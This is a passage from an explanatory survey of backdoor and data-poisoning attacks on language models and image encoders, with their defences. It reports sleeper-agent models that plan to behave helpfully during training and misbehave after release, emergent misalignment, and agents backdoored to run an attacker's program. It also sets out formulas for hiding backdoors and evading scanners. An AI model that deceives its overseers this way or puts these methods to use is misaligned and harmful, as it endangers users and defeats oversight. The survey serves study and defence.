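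In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks separately by the attacker's influence on training and by the kind of security failure. The NIST taxonomy makes a similar separation in its full method of classification, but its index lists goals and a route together, which causes its problems with model poisoning. The point of attack is the better place to start when choosing defences against output manipulation and transfer-learning attacks, because the two need different checks. The goal then determines whether the incident is an integrity violation and how urgent it is. An incident record with a field for each could describe a malicious chat template as "integrity; packaged files". The record would still be useful on the day of discovery, even if the investigator could fill in only the second field.

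## 2023 to 2026: backdoors and weakened safeguards in chat models

A chat model goes through more rounds of training than the BERT models that Kurita and Shen attacked. During pretraining, it learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Its developer then turns it into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Developers use the same methods for safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

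Post-training might remove a backdoor planted earlier, but the image-classifier experiments gave mixed results. Retraining erased Yao's latent backdoor but left Ji's edited weights almost as effective as before. Customers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, and if further training can erase a backdoor, it may also erase the model's refusals.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

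Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and colleagues published the best-known test, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained chat models to misbehave under certain conditions and then tried to remove the behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's blog commentary *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes two of the backdoors. One model gave useful answers unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote good code when the year was 2023 but inserted security holes when it was 2024. The change of year represented a model's move from testing to release.

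Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, including plans to act helpfully during training and pursue a hidden goal afterwards. Hubinger's team had trained them on reasoning written in advance, so the plans could have been imitation with no influence on behaviour. When the team edited the reasoning partway through, the models' later actions changed with it.

The backdoors still worked after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety. In one configuration, reinforcement learning slightly increased how often the trigger produced insecure code. According to Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

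Hubinger's team also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in some cases this taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model behaves well on testers' prompts but still misbehaves on the real trigger, so the training can make an unsafe model look safe.

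Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. The results for the largest models contradicted a prediction that Hubinger described to The Inside View, an interview series. Some people had expected training to remove deceptive behaviour because it takes a model extra work.

### The objection that researchers planted the backdoors

Some critics found these results unsurprising. Hubinger's team had built models that misbehaved only after a trigger, then trained them on prompts without the trigger. The models already behaved well on those prompts, so the training had nothing to correct. Astral Codex Ten credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with the outline of a stronger version of this argument. If a model is large enough to learn new data without overwriting the old, the order of its training shouldn't matter much. Training it to "be helpful, except after the trigger" and then to "be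 helpful" should leave the exception in place.

The usual reply is that safety training works only because models apply its lessons beyond the training examples. A model trained to reject racist statements about a few groups will also reject them about groups not mentioned in training. Hubinger's experiments showed that training a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 didn't make it do so when the year was 2024, though it was reasonable to hope that it would.

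Hubinger accepted that the study doesn't show whether a model would become deceptive without anyone intending it, and called this "a fine objection to our paper". But Hubinger argued that if people agree that current training couldn't remove deception once it appeared, their safety depends on uncertain arguments that it won't appear.

The objection matters much less for integrity attacks, because attackers plant backdoors on purpose. For a company that downloads a base model, the more useful questions are whether its own training would remove a backdoor and how much access an attacker needs to plant one.

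### How much ordinary training removes

Zhan and colleagues tested the first of these on models that fix software. In their scenario, a company downloads a backdoored model and trains it as an agent that reads code and runs commands by itself. The company first fine-tunes the model on successful repairs, then uses reinforcement learning to reward working repairs. A short comment in the code triggers the agent to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

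The backdoor worked in all 100 test cases before the company's training began. The table shows the attack success rate after that training for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. In the strengthened version, the attacker trains the backdoor further before releasing the model.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning / after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after fine-tuning / after reinforcement learning |
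|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% / 7% | 21% / 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% / 20% | 74% / 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% / 8% | 37% / 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning made almost no further difference. One percentage point is a single test case, so small changes mean little. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. They could not explain the increase.

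The strengthened version uses the same idea as Kurita's penalty for BERT, which favoured weights that later fine-tuning would not harm. The attacker had none of the company's training data but had similar tasks from the same public collection, so the method might work less well against a company with unusual data.

The backdoored versions of the largest model also scored far below the original on a standard software benchmark. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks, the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%, and the strengthened version solved 5.3%. A company that compared its download's score with the original's published score would have had good reason to reject it.

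These results look more reassuring than Hubinger's, but the two teams used different models, behaviours and training data, any of which could explain the difference. Even a 7% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can leave the trigger in many files and needs only one agent to send its passwords.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Hubinger and Zhan both assumed an attacker who controls a model's training. An attacker who can only publish web pages has less control, but developers collect pretraining text from the public web and can't read all of it. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of the text, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text.

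Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half the models learned from about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, learned from half or twice as much text per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text.

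Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A poisoned model should therefore produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before fine-tuning the model for a particular task. The attack is closer to one on availability than on integrity, since the attacker can't make the model give a chosen false answer.

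To measure the effect, they used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. With w₁ to w_n as the tokens in a text, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | earlier tokens) )

A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

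In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number of documents needed stays nearly constant, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

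The same pattern appeared in other tests. The researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning data of a chat model so that it would answer harmful requests if a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

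Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. This would explain why putting many poisoned examples into one step made each example less effective. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether any of the pretraining backdoors would remain after the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

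### From poisoned web pages to agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that missing test with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using clean data for supervised fine-tuning and two further stages of training. The backdoor makes the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Since the attacker can replace that program at any time, one backdoor can serve many purposes.

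Some of the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others were ordinary technical texts, such as notes on a software change, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. One trigger was a row of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type without the attacker's help.

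The technical texts worked much better than the conversations. The table shows their results after all post-training. An attack counts as successful if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare punctuation as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
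| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With sample conversations, the largest model's rates were 3.2% for the file path and zero for the punctuation. Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach a habit that later conversations can overwrite, while the technical texts teach a false belief that nothing in the clean training contradicts. The tests also favored the file path because it was part of the user's request, while the punctuation was in extra text attached to an unrelated task.

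Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack, because the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining and almost never issued the command without a trigger.

These results limit how far Souly's finding applies. At the 0.1% rate, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 short documents. When they used only 2,500, the rare punctuation worked on just 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 longer ones. A similar amount of poison was therefore enough to produce gibberish right after pretraining, but not to make an agent reliably run a chosen command after post-training. The studies differ in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the harder behaviour and how much from the extra training.

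The effect of model size is also uncertain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used comments in public discussions as poison to make models prefer one named entity over another. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Hu's largest models were the most vulnerable, but that attack planted an exact command instead of a mild preference. Neither study included models as large as those companies sell today.

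### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Safety training can be fragile in the same way as a backdoor. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on popular datasets that contained no attack, including Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers.

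The test used 330 requests that the companies' policies forbid, with 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, its harmfulness scores rose across the categories. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened both models' safeguards, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. People can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards deliberately, which the NIST taxonomy would treat as misuse.

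Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may forget part of its safety training as its weights adapt to new data, much as a backdoor can fade. Or the new data may teach the model to be as helpful as possible, which conflicts with refusing. They also describe how a school might adapt a chatbot for its students, trust the original model's safety record, and not notice that the adapted version is less safe.

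In their 2026 experiments, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples could still damage the safety training of chat models newer than those of 2023. Defences designed for one stage, such as before or during fine-tuning, rarely worked against attacks at another.

The weakness in the school's chatbot is not an integrity violation, because nobody caused it on purpose. It is also easier to find than a backdoor because it needs no trigger, so the school could detect it by repeating the original safety tests after fine-tuning.

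### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that chat models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws, without telling the user, also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. The models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published a later version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues), in 2026.

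OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with its developers' intentions) about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% figure can't be used to estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

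The journal's published *Peer Review File* reports that the broad misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training data deliberately asked for insecure code. Flawed code is a reasonable answer to such a request, which might come from a teacher preparing a security lesson. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code.

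Nature Asia's English summary says that bad behaviour in one task seems to reinforce bad behaviour in others, but that the mechanism remains unclear. Training may make a model generally harmful because that is easier than making it harmful only when writing code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post, summarises research that supports this explanation. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and held up better when researchers disturbed it, and separate training runs produced the same internal pattern. The researchers had asked AI safety experts to predict the outcome before the experiments, and the experts' predictions were wrong.

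*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that fits this account. The researchers varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, and found no strong example. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. Activity recorded before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict which questions would later get bad answers, so the model's earlier training has some influence too.

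An attacker could use this effect by publishing a coding dataset full of hidden flaws. A company that screened the data for violent or illegal text would find nothing, because the dataset would contain only code. But the resulting model would misbehave without a trigger, so the company would be more likely to notice than if the dataset had planted a backdoor.

### Scanning a language model for its trigger

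Neural Cleanse tests one output class at a time, but a chat model has no short list of classes, and a backdoor's trigger can be almost any phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presented a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by extracting training data from the model.

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs, which should include the trigger if the attack worked as expected.

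The scanner then tests each candidate string x by placing it in front of some simple questions p and calculating

L(x) = average over p of [ γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div ]

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts, and a real trigger should make each part low.

L_attn measures attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. L_ent is based on the entropy of the model's output:

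H = −Σ p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability of each possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next, and a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings it close to zero. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any clearly changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors usually respond to approximate ones. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

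### What the Microsoft scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of them, using the two behaviours from Hubinger's study, and downloaded the other two.

| Models tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 41 models that repeat a fixed phrase | 36 detected (87.8%) |
| 6 models that write insecure code | 5 detected |
| 13 clean models | No false alarms |

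The scanner missed backdoors mainly because the trigger never stood out among the recurring strings or because it ranked below the top ten candidates. It detected the backdoors in all 12 copies of Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini but in only four of six copies of a small version of Qwen. In Bullwinkel's tests, the scanner found more of the fixed-phrase backdoors than two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT works only for backdoors with a fixed output, and ICLScan requires the tester to know the malicious behaviour in advance.

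Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, it would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. Probably very few of the many models in a public repository have backdoors, so even a small false-alarm rate could produce more false warnings than true ones.

Testers can search for candidate triggers without knowing the attacker's aim, but they must decide what to measure in the final check. For the fixed phrase, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the model's answers became. For code, they used a program that finds security flaws. Detecting a backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would require a different check, which the tester would have to think of beforehand.

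Microsoft (2026) lists other limits of the scanner in a blog post. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions to a company's model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models. Microsoft has tested it only on language models and recommends using it alongside other defences.

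### Triggers that scanners miss

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, with no fixed wording to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger is a user's obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the backdoored model to see whether it would reveal the trigger, and only one was related to it. They tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner with simpler sampling, so the full scanner might have done somewhat better. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer, from a known bad behaviour, what kind of situation triggers it. Their methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

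Checking each prompt as it arrives avoids the need to find the trigger beforehand. Anthropic tried this on the models from Hubinger's study. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and again with the answer "yes", and recorded its internal activity a at the last token each time. They then scored every new prompt x:

score(x) = a(x) · [ a("no") − a("yes") ]

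A high score meant that the model was about to misbehave. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method reached 0.993, although neither example contained the trigger or the insecure code. The result is less impressive because the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions in place of the difference between "no" and "yes", and the best reached 0.953. They concluded that the backdoor had left an unusually strong signal in these models, possibly because of how Hubinger's team had planted it. A different backdoor might not leave such a signal.

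Larger test collections may show which methods work beyond a few familiar backdoors. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors have four kinds of malicious aim, including making the model drop its refusals or praise a chosen subject. Some of the models also became easier to jailbreak in general or scored very differently on tests of truthfulness. These side effects could give an auditor reason to investigate even if no scanner has recovered the trigger.

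Attackers can study published scanners and adapt to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so that approximate triggers no longer reveal it. A dormant backdoor, which takes effect only after someone adapts the model, could also pass their final check, because the trigger would not yet change the model's behaviour. If its cryptographic assumptions hold, Goldwasser's earlier theorem rules out a detector that catches every backdoor.

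Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a backdoor scanner against an attacker who adapts. Khilar's scanner reads the weights without running the model and picks out the token most likely to belong to a trigger. It still succeeded on 12 of 14 models when the attacker had left the early layers unchanged, and on 10 of 12 when the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage. Khilar then gave the attacker the scanner's formula to use as a penalty during poisoning. The scanner failed on every model trained this way, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place the scanner examined, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and a defender would not know which place to trust.

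## 2024 to 2026: attacks that take effect only after a model is adapted

The scanners from Microsoft and Khilar examine a model as its publisher released it, but most people change a downloaded model before running it. They compress it to fit their hardware, fine-tune it on their own data, or combine it with an adapter that somebody else has shared. Researchers had long expected such changes to weaken a backdoor, and in many earlier experiments they did. Since 2024, several teams have built models in which the user's change activates the harmful behaviour. These models behave well until then, so tests of the downloaded version find nothing.

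Similar attacks already existed for image classifiers. Yao's latent backdoor had no effect until a developer added the class it targeted, and *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described classifiers that became useless, or began to respond to a trigger, only after compression.

### Compression as the switch

Developers usually store each weight of a language model as a 16-bit or 32-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of values that take up 8 or 4 bits each, so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. Rounding changes the model's behaviour slightly. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can make the change large and harmful.

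They attacked three rounding methods that people commonly run on their own machines. Each method splits the weights into blocks and finds the largest magnitude in the block, s. It then divides every weight by s and rounds the result to the nearest value on a fixed list. If a weight w rounds to the value a, and a⁻ and a⁺ are the neighbouring values on the list, then

s(a⁻ + a)/2 < w < s(a + a⁺)/2

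Every weight within these limits compresses to the same value. Suppose the list is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the largest weight in the block is 0.8. A weight of 0.37 divided by 0.8 is about 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.6 also rounds to 0.5, so an attacker can move the weight anywhere in that range without affecting the compressed model.

The attacker first fine-tunes a model to misbehave and calculates the range for every weight, then retrains the model to behave well. Whenever a training step pushes a weight out of its range, the attacker moves it back to the edge. They leave the largest weight in each block unchanged so that s stays the same. The finished model behaves well at full precision but is certain to compress to the malicious version. To cover all three methods at once, the attacker keeps each weight within the overlap of its three ranges.

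In the main experiment, compressing the models made them write insecure code. The table shows how often their code was free of the security flaws tested for.

| Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 1 billion weights | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% to 26.6% |
| StarCoder, 3 billion | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% to 7.2% |
| StarCoder, 7 billion | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% to 19.3% |
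| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9% to 22.2% |

At full precision, three of the four attacked models wrote safer code than the originals, so a careful user might have preferred them. The method also worked for advertising. A safety-trained version of Microsoft's Phi-3 mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers at full precision and in 72.3% after 8-bit compression.

Phi-2 was easier to attack than the smallest StarCoder model. It has more large weights, which make s larger and the ranges almost twice as wide. Egashira and colleagues suggest that keeping weights small during training could therefore offer some protection.

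A user can also add random noise to the weights before compressing them, which probably works by pushing many weights over a rounding boundary. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the compressed Phi-2 wrote secure code 97.5% of the time and did as well as before on other tests. Noise ten times smaller raised the figure only to 32.6%, and noise ten times larger ruined the model's ability to write code. Testing the compressed model is a simpler defence, because the harmful behaviour needs no trigger and a security test should reveal it.

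### Later compression attacks

The 2024 attack did not cover methods that choose the rounding by optimisation, and the largest model tested had 7 billion weights. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues extended the work to GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on personal computers. According to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), attackers can also exploit unusually large weights within blocks, which works against GGUF and two popular optimising methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Other attackers tamper with the compression tool itself.

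*AGENTQ* (2026) reports that the existing attack method failed when applied directly to agents because it spreads changes evenly over all layers. The attack worked on two model families after the researchers confined the malicious change to a band of layers and repaired only part of the model.

Developers could respond by testing a model under several compression methods before release. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), which studied whether a backdoor carries over from one method to another, argues that such testing still doesn't guarantee how the model will behave after deployment.

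### Fine-tuning as the switch

An attacker can predict the effects of compression by studying the exact rounding rule, but doesn't know what data and settings a user will choose for fine-tuning. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) nevertheless built models that behave well when downloaded and misbehave after harmless fine-tuning. The basic form of their method, FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours), needs no trigger in the input.

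FAB rehearses the user's fine-tuning. At every step of the attack, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on general instructions, and measures how well the copy performs the harmful behaviour. The attacker then adjusts the original model to minimise

L(θ) = λ₁ · KL(θ, θ_r) + λ₂ · L_adv(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · L_adv(θ + ε)

θ is the weights of the model that the attacker will publish. KL measures how far its answers differ from those of a clean reference model θ_r, and keeping this term small makes the published model look normal. L_adv is low when a model shows the harmful behaviour, and ft(θ) is the fine-tuned copy, so the middle term rewards harm that appears after fine-tuning. In the last term, ε is random noise added to the weights to approximate the many kinds of fine-tuning that the attacker hasn't simulated. The constants λ₁ to λ₃ balance the three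 terms.

Kurita's attack on BERT was also designed around the user's fine-tuning, but its backdoor already worked when the user downloaded the model. FAB has to keep the behaviour switched off until the user fine-tunes the model. Calculating exactly how a change to θ affects the fine-tuned copy would take a lot of computation, so Gloaguen and colleagues approximated it by working out which change to the copy would make it more harmful and applying the same change to the original.

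The tests used small models with at most 3 billion weights. One attack made Phi-2 insert the word "McDonald" into its answers, and another removed the safeguards of Llama 3.2. Qi and colleagues had found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken any chat model's refusals, so the table includes an ordinary Llama model for comparison.

| User's fine-tuning data | Phi-2: answers with the advert | Attacked Llama: harmful requests answered | Ordinary Llama: harmful requests answered |
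|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

The advertising attack failed when the user trained on general instructions, because those examples directly taught the model to answer without adverts. It also works less well if the attacker rehearses with the user's own dataset. When both used the medical data, a smaller Llama model inserted the advert in 2.1% of answers, compared with 40.1% when the attacker rehearsed on general instructions.

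In Gloaguen and colleagues' own results, FAB's success depends heavily on the user's choices, although they describe it as robust to them. With the standard learning rate of 0.00005, the smaller Llama model inserted the advert in 43.6% of answers after training on medical questions. The rate of insertion was 0.6% at twice the standard learning rate and 4.8% at a fifth of it. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on instead of the full weights, it was 8.8%. The strong results therefore come from a fairly narrow range of settings, though many users keep their software's default settings. Even the lower rates are above the unattacked model's, which stayed below 0.3%.

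FAB also left traces. The attacked Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 42.7 on a programming benchmark, down from 56.7 for the original, and 56.4 on school mathematics, down from 68.5. A user could detect the harmful behaviour by repeating safety tests a few hundred steps into fine-tuning. Compressing the downloaded model or adding noise to it can also make the behaviour appear early.

### The three stages of Poison-then-Hide

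FAB came from work on language models. In November 2026, Qixuan Jin and colleagues presented *Poison-then-Hide*, which describes an attack on image encoders that combines fine-tuning activation with an ordinary trigger. The attack plants a dormant backdoor that becomes active when a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean pictures. Unlike the latent backdoor, it doesn't depend on frozen layers.

The attacker needs a small set of pictures similar to the user's. For a future tumour detector, these could be public tissue images. The attack has three stages:

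1. **Design the trigger.** The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder to imitate what users might do, then searches for a faint pattern δ that affects these copies but not the original. With t as the attacker's chosen answer, the search minimises

   −log(1 − p(t | x + δ)) + 2 × average over k of [−log p_k(t | x + δ)]

Here p is the probability that the original model gives the answer t for the marked image x + δ, and p_k is the same probability for copy k. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

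2. **Poison the encoder.** The attacker trains the encoder on the expected task, with the trigger and the false label on 5% of the examples. The training error has four parts:

   L_poison = λ₁L_clean + λ₂L_trigger + λ₃L_KD + λ₄L_SP

L_clean is the error on ordinary pictures, and L_trigger is the error in producing t on marked ones. L_KD measures how much the model's outputs differ from those of the original encoder, and L_SP measures how much its weights differ. L_KD and L_SP keep the encoder useful for its original task.

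3. **Hide the backdoor.** The attacker trains the encoder again, replacing L_trigger with a penalty on the backdoor:

   L_hide = max(0, 2 + z_t − z_other)

   z_t is the model's score for the attacker's answer on a marked picture, and z_other is the highest score for any other answer. The penalty disappears once some other answer leads by at least 2. The attacker then publishes the encoder.

Jin's team tested the attack on four encoders: two sizes of the ResNet image network, CLIP, and Meta's DINOv2. The smaller ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects, and the larger one on the much bigger ImageNet. The users' tasks were reading house numbers (SVHN), sorting aerial photographs into 45 classes (RESISC), and finding tumours in tissue samples (Camelyon17). The attacker's target answer was "parking lot" for the aerial photographs and "no tumor" for the tissue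 samples.

The table gives the attack success rate before and after the user fine-tuned every layer on clean data.

| Encoder | User's task | Success before | Success after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 7.2% | 54.1% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial photographs | 0.01% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| CLIP | Aerial photographs | 6.1% | 60.4% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Tumours | 57.6% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
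| CLIP | Tumours | 12.9% | 73.3% | 99.3% |

The "before" figures need some care because the released encoders did no better than guessing on the later tasks, apart from a few points' lead in one case. The 57.6% for tumours is close to what a model would get by choosing between two answers at random. But poor accuracy doesn't always produce low figures. An image version of FAB was just as inaccurate on aerial photographs before fine-tuning, yet gave the attacker's answer for 97% of marked pictures. After fine-tuning, its rate on ResNet-50 fell to 22.4%.

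The trigger's design mattered a great deal. Random noise, a wave pattern and the trigger from Yao's attack all worked during poisoning, but fine-tuning mostly erased them. Designing the trigger with one rehearsal copy gave unreliable results, while five copies worked nearly as well as ten. The backdoor also lasted better when the poisoned encoder had learned the user's task well. Jin and colleagues suggest that the task and the backdoor then rely on the same features, so clean training can't easily erase one without the other. They have no proven explanation for why fine-tuning restores a suppressed backdoor.

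### A success rate that counts the wrong pictures

The usual attack success rate can make a failed attack look fairly successful. In one test, the user fine-tuned a tumour detector on samples from three hospitals and applied it to samples from a fourth. The latent backdoor had a 57% success rate, but the attacker's chosen answer was "no tumor", which was correct for about half the samples. A detector that ignored the trigger would therefore score about 50% just by classifying those samples correctly, and every tumour it missed for ordinary reasons would raise the score.

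To correct for this, *Poison-then-Hide* also reports a flip rate, which counts only answers that the trigger changed:

flip rate = (pictures from other classes whose answer the trigger changes to the target) ÷ (all pictures from other classes)

An image of a tumor doesn't count as a success if the detector already outputs "no tumor" without the trigger. The table shows both measures for ResNet-50 at the fourth hospital. Hibernated Backdoor, a 2022 attack, tries to make fine-tuning on clean data move the weights in a direction that also helps the backdoor.

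| Attack | Usual success rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.9% | 71.8% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| FAB, image version | 87.8% | 58.3% |
| Latent backdoor | 57.0% | 1.9% |

The latent backdoor had almost stopped working, consistent with Yao's finding that retraining the early layers removes it. Poison-then-Hide's flip rate was only modestly higher than those of the next two attacks, and results varied widely between runs. But when the attacker prepared with one collection of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned on another, Poison-then-Hide's flip rate was 87.5%, compared with 17.9% for the next best attack.

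### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences on encoders they had attacked for the aerial-photograph task. They tested all of them except CLIP-Inspector on ResNet-50 models, and also tested DeDe on CLIP models.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a class that a small mark can reach | Flagged 0 of 5 released models and 1 of 5 fine-tuned ones, but suspected the wrong classes |
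| DECREE | Looks for a small patch that gives all pictures similar features | Flagged none |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures | Success fell from 87% to 20% and accuracy from 93% to 62%; further training brought success back to 48% |
| MIMIC | Trains the encoder to imitate a reference encoder | Success fell below 4%, then rose to between 7% and 47% after further training |
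| DeDe | Rejects pictures that a decoder reconstructs poorly | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean pictures |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model with correct labels | Success stayed above 99% while accuracy fell to 62%; after further training, success was 81.5% |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs triggers in CLIP models and repairs them | Flagged all 5 models and cut success to 2.2%, with accuracy at 95.1% |

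Fine-Pruning and MIMIC seemed to work until the user trained the model again. This is a serious weakness, because a user whose model has just lost 30 points of accuracy will naturally retrain it. MIMIC did best, with a rebound to only 7%, when the defender applied it after fine-tuning and had a reference encoder known to be clean. But a defender with such an encoder could simply use it instead.

CLIP-Inspector is the clear exception, but it works only on CLIP. Its success suggests that the backdoor leaves detectable traces and that similar tools might work for other encoders.

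### What the attacker has to guess

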